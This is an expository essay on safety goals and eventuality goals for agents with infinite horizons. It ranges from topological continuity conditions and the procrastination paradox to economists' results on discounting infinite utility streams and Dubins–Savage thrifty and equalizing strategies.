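# Safety goals and eventuality goals for agents that can always defer

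## Background: goals judged over an endless future

A safety goal requires that something bad never happens, while an eventuality goal requires that something good happens at some point, with no deadline. The difference matters most for an agent that runs forever and can always put the good thing off. There is no moment at which such an agent has broken an eventuality goal, because it always has time left to meet it, yet it may fail the goal by never doing the good thing. Economists, gambling theorists, computer scientists, philosophers and AI researchers have all encountered this problem, usually under different names.

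In a simple example, an agent has one button and an endless sequence of steps, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step, it either presses the button or waits. After the first press, the button stays down and nothing further counts. Deferral means waiting while a later press remains possible. Because the steps never run out, the agent can defer at every step until it presses.

### Histories and their limits

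A history is an infinite sequence of the agent's actions and observations, one pair per step. A prefix is the first t steps of a history, for some finite t. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every prefix, and a utility function assigns a number to each complete history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses this setting, with finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. It extends AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, to goals other than reward. When chance is involved, a policy can lead to many histories, and its value is the probability-weighted average of their utilities. The button involves no chance, so a policy that does not randomise leads to exactly one history, and histories differ only in when the agent presses the button.

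At any moment the agent has seen only a prefix of the history, but the utility depends on the whole history. Measuring how much a prefix reveals requires a distance between histories. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, use the standard distance, in which two different histories that agree for exactly k steps are 2⁻ᵏ apart. For example, the history where the agent presses at step 5 and the one where it presses at step 9 agree for four steps, so they are 1/16 apart. Two histories are close if an observer watching from the start needs a long time to tell them apart, regardless of their utilities.

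For the first n − 1 steps, pressing at step n gives the same history as never pressing. The distance between the two histories is therefore 1 for n = 1, 1/2 for n = 2 and 1/4 for n = 3, and it shrinks to zero as n grows. So the histories "press at step 1", "press at step 2", "press at step 3" and so on all contain a press, but they converge to the history in which the agent never presses.

This distance determines which sets of histories are open and which are closed. A set is open if each of its members has a finite prefix whose every continuation is also in the set. Eventuality goals are open sets. For example, "pressed at some time" is open because no continuation can undo a press. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, or equivalently if the histories outside it form an open set. "Never pressed" is closed because any history outside it contains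 a press at some finite step. It is a safety goal, meaning that every history that fails it has a finite prefix that already guarantees the failure. "Pressed at some time" is not closed, because histories with ever later presses converge to a history without one. With a deadline, the goal becomes closed as well as open. For example, the first ten steps determine whether "pressed by step 10" holds.

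The space of all histories is also compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of histories has a subsequence that converges to some history. Only finitely many action-observation pairs are possible at step 1, so infinitely many histories in the sequence begin with the same pair. Infinitely many of those also agree at step 2, and so on. These shared pairs form a single history, and the sequence contains histories that agree with it for any given number of steps, so a subsequence converges to it. Compactness depends on the number of options being finite. If the agent could name any whole number at step 1, histories beginning with 1, 2, 3 and so on would all differ at step 1, and no subsequence would converge.

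Policies have the same structure. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) measures the distance between two policies by the first step at which they choose differently after some prefix, and proves that the space of policies is compact. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a textbook treatment, covers policies that randomise. It defines a sequence of policies as convergent if the action probabilities converge after each fixed prefix. Compactness then follows from Tychonoff's theorem, which states that any product of compact spaces is compact. For example, the policy "wait until step n, then press" converges to "always wait" as n grows. Compactness ensures that a sequence of ever later plans has a limit plan, but that limit may be a bad plan.

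### Continuity, upper semicontinuity and four utilities

How good the limit is depends on the utility function. After the agent has lived through the first t steps of a history, the ceiling is the least upper bound on the utility of all continuations, and the floor is the greatest lower bound. As t grows, the ceiling never rises and the floor never falls. In the definition that Wyeth and Hutter adopt, a utility function is continuous if, along every history, both the ceiling and the floor converge to that history's utility.

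*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) uses a version with a horizon. For every margin ε there is a number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps differ in utility by at most ε. The two definitions are equivalent on a compact space, even though this one requires a single H to work for all histories. Boker and colleagues call a utility with such a horizon "discounting". The familiar example is a discounted sum, in which the weight on rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

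Upper semicontinuity is the half of continuity that requires the ceiling to converge to the actual utility. It does not constrain the floor. If histories approach a limit history, the limit is therefore worth at least as much as they are in the long run. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the usual topological definition, that for every number y the points with value below y form an open set. For histories, this means that whenever a history is worth less than y, some finite prefix is enough to prove it. Boker and colleagues reach the same condition from program verification, where the distinction between safety and liveness goes back to 1977. They call a numerical property safe if every false claim of the form "this history is worth at least v" is refuted by some finite prefix of the history. For real-valued utilities, this is the same as upper semicontinuity. A utility of 1 for success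 and 0 for failure is upper semicontinuous exactly when the set of successes is closed, that is, when the goal is a safety goal.

Four utilities for the button show how these conditions come apart:

- The never-press utility is 1 for never pressing and 0 for pressing at any step.
- The any-time utility is 1 for pressing at any step and 0 for never pressing.
- The later-is-better utility is n/(n+1) for pressing at step n and 0 for never pressing.
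- The sooner-is-better utility is 0.9ⁿ for pressing at step n and 0 for never pressing.

We need to check only the history without a press, because in every other history the press comes at a finite step, and from then on the ceiling and the floor are the same.

| Utility | Ceiling after t waits | Floor after t waits | Utility of never pressing | Continuous? | Upper semicontinuous? | Best history |
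|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-press | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | Never pressing |
| Any-time | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No | Any history with a press |
| Later-is-better | 1, which no history reaches | 0 | 0 | No | No | None |
| Sooner-is-better | 0.9ᵗ⁺¹ | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Press at step 1 |

After 43 waits, the sooner-is-better utility is determined to within 0.01, because a press at step 44 gives a utility of about 0.0097 and any later press gives less. Waiting never narrows the range of the any-time utility, which could still be 0 or 1 even after a million waits.

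An upper semicontinuous function on a compact space always attains its maximum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* states this as a general version of Weierstrass's theorem. This result explains why the never-press and sooner-is-better utilities have best histories. Upper semicontinuity is not necessary for a maximum, however, since the any-time utility is not upper semicontinuous and still has infinitely many best histories.

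Requiring continuity also rules out some goals. Because ever later presses converge to never pressing, a continuous utility must give a very late press almost the same value as no press. Someone who thinks that a press in the far future is as good as a press today, and much better than no press, cannot express this with a continuous utility, or even with an upper semicontinuous one. Making the utility safe afterwards does not always preserve the goal either. Boker and colleagues define a "safety closure", which raises each history's value by as little as possible until the result is safe. It does this by replacing each history's value with the limit of its ceiling. For the any-time utility, the closure gives 1 to every history, including the one without a press, so it no longer distinguishes pressing from never pressing. The result is arguably worse for the later-is-better utility. Its closure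 has a best history, but that history is never pressing, which is now worth 1, while every actual press is worth less.

### Three causes of endless deferral

An agent may wait forever because there is no best plan, because waiting looks as good as acting at every step, or because it wrongly trusts that a successor will act. These faults look identical from outside, but a remedy for one may not fix the others.

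The later-is-better utility has no best plan, because pressing one step later is always better. This alone doesn't force an agent to wait forever. An agent content with 0.99 can press at step 99. It defers endlessly only if it insists on every available improvement, one step at a time. Wyeth and Hutter give almost the same example as a warning. In their version, an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, with no discount for delay, so it is wise to act eventually but always better to act one step later.

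Chance can turn even a plain eventuality goal, such as reaching a target at some time, into a problem of this kind. *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games* (2011) recounts a classic game in which a player moves along an endless row of states and may leave at any point to try for a target. A player who leaves at position N reaches the target with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. Leaving later is always better, but a player who never leaves never reaches the target, so no strategy is optimal.

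The button has no such odds. Pressing now is a best plan for the goal "press at some time", because it earns the full utility of 1. The lack of a maximum therefore cannot explain why an agent with the any-time utility would wait forever.

After any finite number of waits, the best utility the agent can still attain is 1. Pressing the button secures it, and waiting leaves it attainable. Suppose the agent's rule is to choose, at each step, any action that keeps the best attainable utility as high as possible. Pressing and waiting tie under this rule at every step, so the agent can keep waiting forever and end up with 0. It has made no error about what is attainable, and it could have waited any finite number of steps and then pressed the button without losing utility.

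The same step-by-step rule works for avoiding something. In the setting of *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games*, a strategy for the player trying to avoid the target is optimal exactly when each of that player's moves preserves the value of the current position. The player trying to reach the target has no such guarantee, because they can preserve the value forever and never reach the target. This difference is the main reason to treat safety goals and eventuality goals separately.

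Algorithms that compute values can run into the same tie. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) describes a game state in which the player who wants a high value can stay put indefinitely, although the state's true value is only 1/2. The algorithm starts from an upper estimate of 1 and picks the action that stays. This leaves the estimate unchanged, so the algorithm picks the same action forever. The estimate can stay at 1 because the value v only has to satisfy v = max(v, 1/2), which holds for every number from 1/2 upwards. The paper's solution is to find the best way out of the loop and use its value. The button agent has a different problem, because it is right that 1 is attainable and fails anyway, whereas the algorithm's estimate is wrong. Penalizing delay would break the button agent's tie. Under the sooner-is-better utility, after t waits, a press earns 0.9ᵗ⁺¹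 and a further wait leaves at most 0.9ᵗ⁺² attainable.

An agent can also wait forever because it mistakenly trusts its successor, the agent that acts at the next step, whether that is the same program or a rewritten one. This false trust can arise when the agent judges waiting by what it predicts the successor will do, rather than by the best outcome that could follow. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with its program unchanged. It therefore reasons that it will then either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It repeats this reasoning at every later step,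 always relying on a future press that never happens. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* describes a similar, earlier problem from computer science, the "procrastinator paradox". A sender transmits a bit in each round unless it believes that the receiver would eventually learn the bit anyway. One solution is for the sender to assume that if it does not send the bit now, it never will. Sending then becomes critical, so the sender sends in every round. The assumption is pessimistic and may not match what the sender later does, but it stops the sender from relying on later rounds.

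## The 1960s onward: economists find that continuity forces impatience

Economists encountered the problem of endless deferral in the theory of saving. A society can consume its output now or invest it and consume more later, and if the future has no end, it can always invest a little longer. Economists describe such a future as a stream x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where xₜ is the utility, or well-being, of the people alive at date t. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much a nation should save if people count equally whenever they live. Much of the later work is about whether anyone can rank endless streams while treating people at all dates equally.

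### Why saving can always look better than consuming

The mathematician David Gale gave the simplest example in 1967. Someone has a cake that never goes stale, and they can eat any amount of it on any day. Each day's utility is the square root of the amount eaten, so a second slice on the same day adds less than the first. All days count equally. Eating the whole cake on day 1 gives a total utility of 1. Eating four equal slices over four days gives 4 × √(1/4) = 2, and eating N equal slices over N days gives √N, which grows without limit. Yet as N grows, these plans converge to the plan of never eating, which has a total utility of 0.

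There is no best plan, and infinite totals are not the cause. A best plan would have to give every day the same amount of cake, because moving a little from a day with more to a day with less raises the total. But the only way to divide one cake equally among infinitely many days is to give each day nothing, and eating the whole cake today is better than that. With discounting, there is a best plan. If each day's utility counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's, the best plan is to eat 19% of the remaining cake every day.

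The economist Tjalling Koopmans found a similar problem in a model of a growing economy. Suppose that the population grows by 3% a year and that the planner counts every person equally, whenever they live. At some point society can stop investing and consume its capital in one splurge. If it waits another year and invests enough to keep capital per head constant, 3% more people can enjoy a splurge of the same size per head. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the 1965 proceedings of a conference at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, Koopmans concluded that delaying the splurge further always increases utility. He called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" in *Econometrica* in 1967. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains that in the limit, society saves everything and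 never takes the splurge.

In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) explained that with population growth of 3% a year, an optimal path exists only if the planner discounts utility by at least 3% a year. A deadline is a poor substitute for discounting, because if the planner looks only a century ahead, consumption is concentrated towards the end of the century while the capital stock runs down to zero.

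Equal weights do not always lead to endless saving, though. Ramsey assumed a constant population and a highest attainable level of utility, which he called bliss. He added up each date's shortfall from bliss instead of its utility. The sum is finite for paths that approach bliss fast enough, so the planner can choose the path with the smallest total shortfall. Koopmans adapted this method to a growing population by replacing bliss with the "golden rule" path, which has the highest consumption per head that the economy can sustain forever. His version works if the planner gives equal weight to generations rather than to people. An optimal path then exists without discounting, so patience alone does not cause the paradox.

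Shiell instead forbids any path on which consumption ever falls. Consumption must fall after a splurge, so this constraint removes any reason to save for one, and the best path rises to the golden rule and stays there. Shiell also builds the constraint into a revised objective that counts consumption above the golden rule as bad. But this objective can rank one path above another on which everyone is better off.

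### Impatience from postulates that do not mention it

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, approached the subject from the other end. Instead of choosing an objective and looking for the best path, he wrote down simple postulates about the ranking of streams and proved that they imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. Impatience here means a preference for having the better of two outcomes earlier. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, a survey of the field, sets out a later version from 1972 with five postulates:

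- Continuity: a small change in a stream does not drastically change its place in the ranking. The size of a change is the largest difference at any single date.
- Sensitivity: a change at date 1 alone makes a difference in at least one case.
- Independence: the comparison of two streams over some dates does not depend on what they have in common at the others. Koopmans applied this to date 1, to dates 1 and 2 together, and to all dates after the first.
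- Stationarity: if two streams start with the same outcome, deleting it and moving everything else one date earlier leaves their comparison unchanged.
- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as good at every date is at least as good overall.

Every complete ranking of bounded streams that meets all five has the form

D(x) = (1 − α)(u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …),

where u gives the utility of each date's consumption and α lies strictly between 0 and 1. So the postulates force the planner to discount, although none of them mentions impatience. It's easy to see why α cannot be 1. With equal weights, raising the utility of every date by one unit would add an infinite amount to the sum.

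The postulates don't fix the size of α, which has a large effect over long periods. In figures that Lauwers reproduces, a dollar invested now must return about $16 after 200 periods if the discount rate is 1.4% per period, and about $206 if the rate is 2.7%.

### Diamond's conflict between three requirements

Could a planner avoid discounting by giving up independence and stationarity? Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined what continuity implies under two topologies, which define differently when two streams are close. His results concern conflicts between continuity and two other requirements. The first is equal treatment, which economists call finite anonymity, under which swapping the utilities of two dates leaves a stream as good as before. The second is a stronger form of sensitivity, the strong Pareto condition, under which raising utility at one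 date without lowering it at any other makes a stream strictly better.

In the product topology, streams converge if they converge at each date separately. This is how histories converged in the previous section, except that utilities may now approach their limits gradually. The conflict has a short proof in this topology. Let eₙ be the stream with one unit of good at date n and nothing at any other date.

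1. By equal treatment, every eₙ is exactly as good as e₁.
2. At any given date, eₙ contains nothing once n has passed that date. So the streams eₙ converge to the empty stream.
3. By continuity, the streams that are at least as good as e₁ form a closed set. Every eₙ is in this set, so its limit, the empty stream, is in it too.
4. The empty stream is therefore at least as good as e₁, which makes one unit of good worth nothing. But by sensitivity e₁ is strictly better than the empty stream, so the three requirements contradict each other.

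Step 3 uses only the half of continuity that corresponds to upper semicontinuity, so the result still holds if the requirement is weakened to upper semicontinuity. It also holds if some pairs of streams are left unranked, because the proof compares only the streams eₙ and the empty stream. The any-time utility for the button treats all press dates equally and values a press above no press, so it cannot be upper semicontinuous.

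Diamond's other version, which he credits to Menahem Yaari, uses the sup topology, where the distance between two streams is the largest difference between them at any date (strictly, the least upper bound of the differences). The short proof no longer works, because eₙ stays at distance 1 from the empty stream however large n is. But the conflict remains if each date's utility can be any number from 0 to 1 and the ranking is complete.

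One way to see this is to give each stream a score. We compare a stream x with constant streams, which have the same utility c at every date. At c = 0 the constant stream is no better than x, and at c = 1 it is no worse. Continuity guarantees a value of c from 0 to 1 at which the two are equally good, and sensitivity guarantees that there is only one. This value can serve as the score of x, and a higher score always means a better stream.

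However, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score, continuous or not, can represent a ranking with equal treatment and strong sensitivity. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) recounts their result. The proof needs only streams of zeros and ones. List the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, .... For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at every date n for which qₙ is less than r, and a 0 at every other date. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros changed to 1. By strong sensitivity, y(r) has a higher score than x(r), so there is a gap between the two scores.

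Now take a larger number s. The stream x(s) has all the ones of x(r) and infinitely many more. A single swap can move the extra 1 in y(r) to one of those additional dates, and by equal treatment this does not change its score. After the swap, x(s) has every 1 that y(r) has and more, so x(s) scores higher than y(r). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, so every real number between 0 and 1 has a separate gap. But each gap contains a fraction, and there are too few fractions for every gap to have its own, because one can list all the fractions but not all the real numbers.

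### What a choice of topology assumes

The Swedish economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson replied to Diamond in 1980. He argued that over an infinite future, continuity is more than a technical convenience and "reflects a value judgement". Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, identify the judgement that the product topology reflects. Suppose someone strictly prefers stream x to stream y. Add a bonus to y from date n onwards, and let the bonus grow as fast as you like as n increases. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo call the preference eventually blind if, for every such x, y and bonus, the person still prefers x once n is large enough.

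Andrade and colleagues prove that every preference that is continuous in the product topology is eventually blind. The product topology is also the finest of the "locally convex" topologies that economists normally use for which this holds. A finer topology makes it harder for streams to converge, so more preferences count as continuous.

Even an ordinary discounted sum can fail this test. If the weights halve at each date, a bonus that doubles each time it moves one date later adds the same amount to the sum however late it arrives. The sum becomes continuous in the product topology if each date's utility has an upper and a lower limit. In 1981, Donald Brown and Lucinda Lewis studied a milder condition they called myopia, in which the bonus stays the same size and only its starting date moves later. Myopia corresponds to the Mackey topology, which lies between the product and sup topologies.

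| Topology | Two streams are close if | Does a single good at date n approach the empty stream as n grows? | Is continuity compatible with equal treatment and strong sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | They nearly agree over a long initial stretch | Yes | No |
| Mackey | Their differences are small after multiplication by weights that shrink to zero, for each such choice of weights | Yes | No |
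| Sup | They differ little at every date | No | No, for complete rankings with utilities from 0 to 1 |
| Summed differences | Their differences over all dates add up to little | No | Yes |

*Equity, continuity, and myopia* (Shinotsuka, 1997) shows that, under the Mackey topology, the only continuous strict preference that treats dates equally is the trivial one, which never prefers any stream to another.

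Svensson's remedy was a topology finer than the sup topology. The last row of the table shows how this can work. If the differences between two streams have a finite total, the sign of that total determines which stream ranks higher. Streams whose differences have no finite total are never close to each other, so one can order them in any way that respects sensitivity without breaking continuity.

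Continuity in the product topology makes the far future negligible, but it also guarantees a best plan. As Andrade and colleagues point out, the plans available within a budget form a compact set in that topology, so any continuous utility has a best plan. Much finer topologies permit equal treatment, but they lose this guarantee and most of what made continuity useful. In the sup topology, for example, any two different streams of zeros and ones are at distance 1, so every utility function on them is continuous, including the later-is-better utility, which has no best plan.

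### Rankings that exist but that nobody can describe

Svensson also proved that complete rankings with equal treatment and strong sensitivity exist. His proof starts with the comparisons that follow from these two requirements. For example, x is better than y if some reshuffling of finitely many dates makes x at least as good as y at every date and better at some date. These comparisons leave many pairs unranked. A theorem that relies on the axiom of choice guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with all of them, but it gives no way of finding one.

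William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that this is unavoidable. As Greinecker and Nielsen summarise their results, any such ranking would yield sets that nobody can construct explicitly, such as a set with no well-defined size in Zame's case. Mathematicians cannot prove that the ranking exists using only a weaker version of the axiom of choice that suffices for nearly all of economics. Lauwers concludes in his survey that a planner can have at most two of completeness, equal treatment and sensitivity, since a ranking that nobody can describe is useless in a policy debate. He would rather give up completeness and leave some pairs of streams unranked.

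Zame had also claimed that any ranking with equal treatment must fail to rank one stream strictly above the other for a very large set of pairs. Greinecker and Nielsen found a counterexample to this claim, although Zame's other theorems still hold. A small change to Svensson's construction gives a ranking that places one stream strictly above the other in almost all pairs, but nobody can find out which stream it places higher in the cases that the axioms leave open.

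Weakening sensitivity is another option. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, only require a stream to rank higher when it is nowhere worse and is strictly better at all but finitely many dates. They prove that a numerical function can combine this condition with equal treatment exactly when the possible utility levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, running endlessly both up and down. Any finite set of levels qualifies, but the full range from 0 to 1 does not, because it contains …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. In that case every ranking that meets both conditions is again impossible to construct.

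Dubey and Laguzzi explicitly construct the function in the cases where it exists. For streams with levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, they count the dates at the lowest level, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts tie, they compare the next level up, and so on, stopping at the first level that occurs infinitely often. With just two levels, good and bad, one bad date makes an otherwise good stream worse, but one good date doesn't improve an otherwise bad stream, because infinitely many bad dates remain. So this particular function can't express the goal of pressing the button once.

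Long-run averages are also insensitive to a single good. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies the ranking of streams by the limit of their average utility over the first T dates. This ranking satisfies continuity, equal treatment and a weaker form of sensitivity. A single good adds 1/T to the average, so its contribution shrinks to zero as T grows, no matter when the good occurs.

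Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, keeps strong sensitivity but sums streams using hyperreal numbers instead of real numbers. The hyperreals include infinite and infinitely small quantities. The stream 1 + 1 + 1 + … has an infinite value ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … has exactly twice that value. Adding 7 at any one date raises the total by exactly 7, and reshuffling finitely many dates leaves the total unchanged. Basu and Mitra's theorem does not apply because the values are not real numbers.

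However, the construction of the hyperreals also uses the axiom of choice. It allows many versions of them, and some sums depend on the version. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is positive in some and negative in others. Ord treats such cases as indeterminate, so in practice his ranking is incomplete, much as Lauwers recommends. Even when the ranking can compare plans, there may be no best one. Gale's cake still has none, because the argument about moving cake between two days also works with hyperreal totals.

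### Whether impatience is a defect

Koopmans had an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but in his Nobel lecture he described the effect of discounting on distant generations as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin". A lower discount rate gives them permanently higher consumption but requires substantially lower consumption now. Koopmans thought that nobody could settle the right rate in the abstract, and that planners should first see what decisions an objective would lead to.

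Kenneth Arrow made the case for discounting more forcefully in 1999, in an argument that Lauwers reports. Suppose an investment by the first generation would benefit every later generation forever. Without discounting, the total gain exceeds any finite loss, so the first generation should sacrifice almost everything. Arrow found this unacceptable. His argument is strong against adding up utilities with equal weights, but weaker against equal treatment in general. Shiell suggests giving extra weight to people who consume less, whenever they live. This protects a poor first generation without discriminating against anyone for being born late.

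The philosopher Henry Sidgwick and Ramsey both rejected discounting on the grounds that the date of a person's happiness does not affect its value. Lauwers adds an example in which one policy for managing a forest gives every generation a utility of 0.25. Under the alternative, n generations live on 0.1 while the forest expands slightly, the next n generations cut it down and enjoy a utility of 1, and everyone after them gets 0. A discounting planner who can choose n prefers to destroy the forest, because doing so gives a discounted average utility of about 0.30 rather than 0.25. Greater patience only postpones the destruction. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, the best plan of this kind has n = 79, and with 0.999 it has n = 798. Even a very patient planner therefore behaves differently from one who treats all generations equally.

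The mathematical difficulties are a weaker argument for discounting than they first appear. A discussant in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* pointed out that if time also stretched back forever, a positive discount rate would fail in a stationary economy, because the weights on past dates would grow without limit. Only a rate of zero would work. The discussant took this to show that such results do not restrict what people may prefer. Planners can't change the past, so it is odd to maximise a sum that includes it, but the discussant seems right that we shouldn't draw ethical conclusions from whether a sum converges. Ord similarly objects that discounting also changes how we rank finite options, merely to avoid a technical problem with infinite ones.

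A planner can also have reason to favour earlier benefits without being impatient. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*, derive an objective that treats people equally while allowing the size of the future population to be uncertain. In the simplest case, each year brings a 1% chance that everything ends. A benefit planned for year n then arrives with probability 0.99ⁿ, so even a planner who cares equally about all dates should prefer it sooner. This works mathematically like a discount factor of 0.99, but here 0.99 is the estimated probability of surviving each year, which the planner should revise if the evidence changes.

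## 1965 to 2018: gambling theory and policies that keep value without collecting it

Economists mostly dealt with endless deferral by discounting. Gambling theorists could not rely on that, because a gambler who wants to reach a certain fortune may not care when. In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out what a strategy needs besides a good choice at every step.

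### The optimality equation

Their question is easiest to state in the language of dynamic programming, a method that solves a many-step problem by finding the value of each state. A state is a description of the present situation that includes everything relevant to the future. Each action brings an immediate reward and leads to a next state, possibly by chance. The optimal value V(s) is the least upper bound on the expected total reward that policies can earn from state s. It satisfies the optimality equation:

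V(s) = the maximum, over the available actions, of (immediate reward + expected V of the next state).

Suppose that pressing the button earns a reward of 1 and ends the problem, while waiting earns nothing and changes nothing. If v is the value of the state in which the button is unpressed, the equation becomes v = max(v, 1). The correct value, 1, is a solution, but so is every larger number. For example, v = 50 works because waiting leads back to the same state, which we have already assumed is worth 50. Discounting removes the false solutions. If each wait multiplies later rewards by 0.9, the equation is v = max(0.9v, 1), and only v = 1 solves it.

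David Blackwell showed in 1967 how to find the correct value without discounting, provided that rewards are never negative. As Peerzada (2024) explains in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, a critique of Blackwell's paper of the same name, the optimal value is the smallest nonnegative solution to the equation. To find it, start with an estimate of 0 for every state and repeatedly apply the equation's right-hand side. For the button, the estimate goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. But the agent can't choose an action from the correct value alone, because with v = 1, pressing and waiting both give 1 in the equation.

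### Thrifty and equalizing strategies

Dubins and Savage's answer separates two ways in which a strategy can fall short. Add the reward that the agent has collected so far to the optimal value of its current state, and call the sum its balance. The balance starts at V, the optimal value of the initial state. It cannot rise on average, because no action is better than optimal, and it falls on average whenever the agent gives up attainable value. The average balance therefore approaches some limit Λ, and

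V ≥ Λ ≥ the expected total that the agent actually collects.

A strategy is thrifty if V = Λ, which means the agent never gives up attainable value. It is equalizing if Λ equals the expected total collected, which means no value remains uncollected in the limit. A strategy is optimal exactly when it is both. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) prove this for nonnegative rewards. They also prove that a strategy is equalizing exactly when the expected optimal value of the agent's current state shrinks to zero over time.

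An agent that waits forever at the button is thrifty, since its balance is always 1. It is not equalizing, because the whole balance is value that it could still collect but never does. An agent that presses at step 5, or at step 5 million, is both thrifty and equalizing.

A randomised policy can fail partially. An agent that presses with a 1% chance at every step will eventually press with probability 1. But if it presses with probability 1/4 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, 1/16 at step 3 and so on, the chance that it never presses is (3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = 1/2. The agent always has some chance of pressing at the next step, yet on average it fails to collect half of the value.

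The same analysis applies to an example by the mathematician Ralph Strauch, which Ross (1972) describes in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*. In state i, the agent can either accept a final reward of 1 − 1/i or move to state i + 1 without receiving a reward. As with the later-is-better utility, no policy achieves the optimal value of 1.

| Problem | Behaviour | Value given up | Value never collected | Expected total |
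|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Press at step 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Button | Wait forever | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Button | Press with probability 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Strauch's example | Accept in state 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Strauch's example | Move on forever | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Strauch's example, no optimal policy exists, because accepting is never thrifty and moving on forever is not equalizing. In the button example, many policies are both thrifty and equalizing, and the agent only has to avoid policies that leave value uncollected.

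When the odds are unfavourable, thriftiness can require large bets. In a game that Ross analyses, a gambler wants to reach a target before going broke and can bet any whole number of dollars up to their current fortune. They win the amount of the bet with probability p and lose it otherwise. Dubins and Savage proved that when p is at most 1/2, bold play is optimal, which means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With p = 0.4, a gambler who has $2 and needs $4 has a 40% chance if they bet both dollars. Betting only $1 first is not thrifty, because it lowers their best possible chance to 35.2%.

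With a fair coin, the chance of reaching $N from $i is i/N, and every bet that cannot overshoot the target preserves that chance. Ross notes that any strategy made up of such bets is optimal. This depends on a rule that the gambler must bet at least $1 each round. If the gambler could sit out, doing so would also preserve the chance, but a gambler who always sat out would never reach the target.

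*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) applies the two conditions to a process that may die out before reaching its target. If every policy is certain to end in success or extinction, no value can remain uncollected, so thriftiness alone is enough to make a policy optimal. Discounting has the same effect when rewards have an upper limit, because the discounted value of the remaining future shrinks to zero whatever the agent does.

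Dubins and Savage proved the theorem using an unusual version of probability theory. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, extended it to the standard version and added conditions for strategies that are only nearly optimal. The theorem also applies to payoffs other than sums of rewards. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) uses it for payoffs that depend on which rewards keep recurring. For these payoffs, an equalizing strategy must keep returning to states whose reward is arbitrarily close to their value.

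Economists often use a different pair of conditions, which *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Karatzas and Sudderth, 2010) compares with the first pair. The Euler equation holds when the planner cannot gain by shifting a little consumption between neighbouring dates, and the transversality condition holds when nothing of value remains unused in the limit. Gale's cake with a discount factor of 0.9 shows why the planner needs both. The Euler equation makes each day's slice 81% of the previous day's but does not fix the size of the first. If the first slice is 19% of the cake, the slices add up to the whole cake. If it is 10%, the Euler equation still holds, but about 47% of the cake is never eaten.

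### Rewards and costs need opposite tests

Checking the whole future is hard, so it would help to have a test that looks at one step at a time. Two such tests are available:

- The forward test starts from the optimal value and checks that every action the agent takes preserves it. This is the same as checking that the policy is thrifty.
- The reverse test starts from the policy's own value, meaning the expected total that it actually earns, and checks that this value satisfies the optimality equation. A policy passes if the agent can never gain by changing one action and then returning to the policy.

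Blackwell studied what is now called positive dynamic programming, in which every reward is zero or positive. *Negative dynamic programming* (Strauch, 1966) studies problems in which every reward is zero or negative and the agent tries to keep the total as close to zero as possible. Each test works in only one of these settings.

| | Rewards | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Does passing the forward test prove that a policy is optimal? | No | Yes |
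| Does passing the reverse test prove that a policy is optimal? | Yes | No |

The policy of waiting forever at the button passes the forward test but fails the reverse test. Its own value is 0, but the right-hand side of the equation is max(0, 1) = 1, because a single press would earn 1. The reverse test works for rewards because no policy earns more than the optimal value, and no nonnegative solution of the equation is smaller than it. A policy whose own value solves the equation must therefore earn the optimal value.

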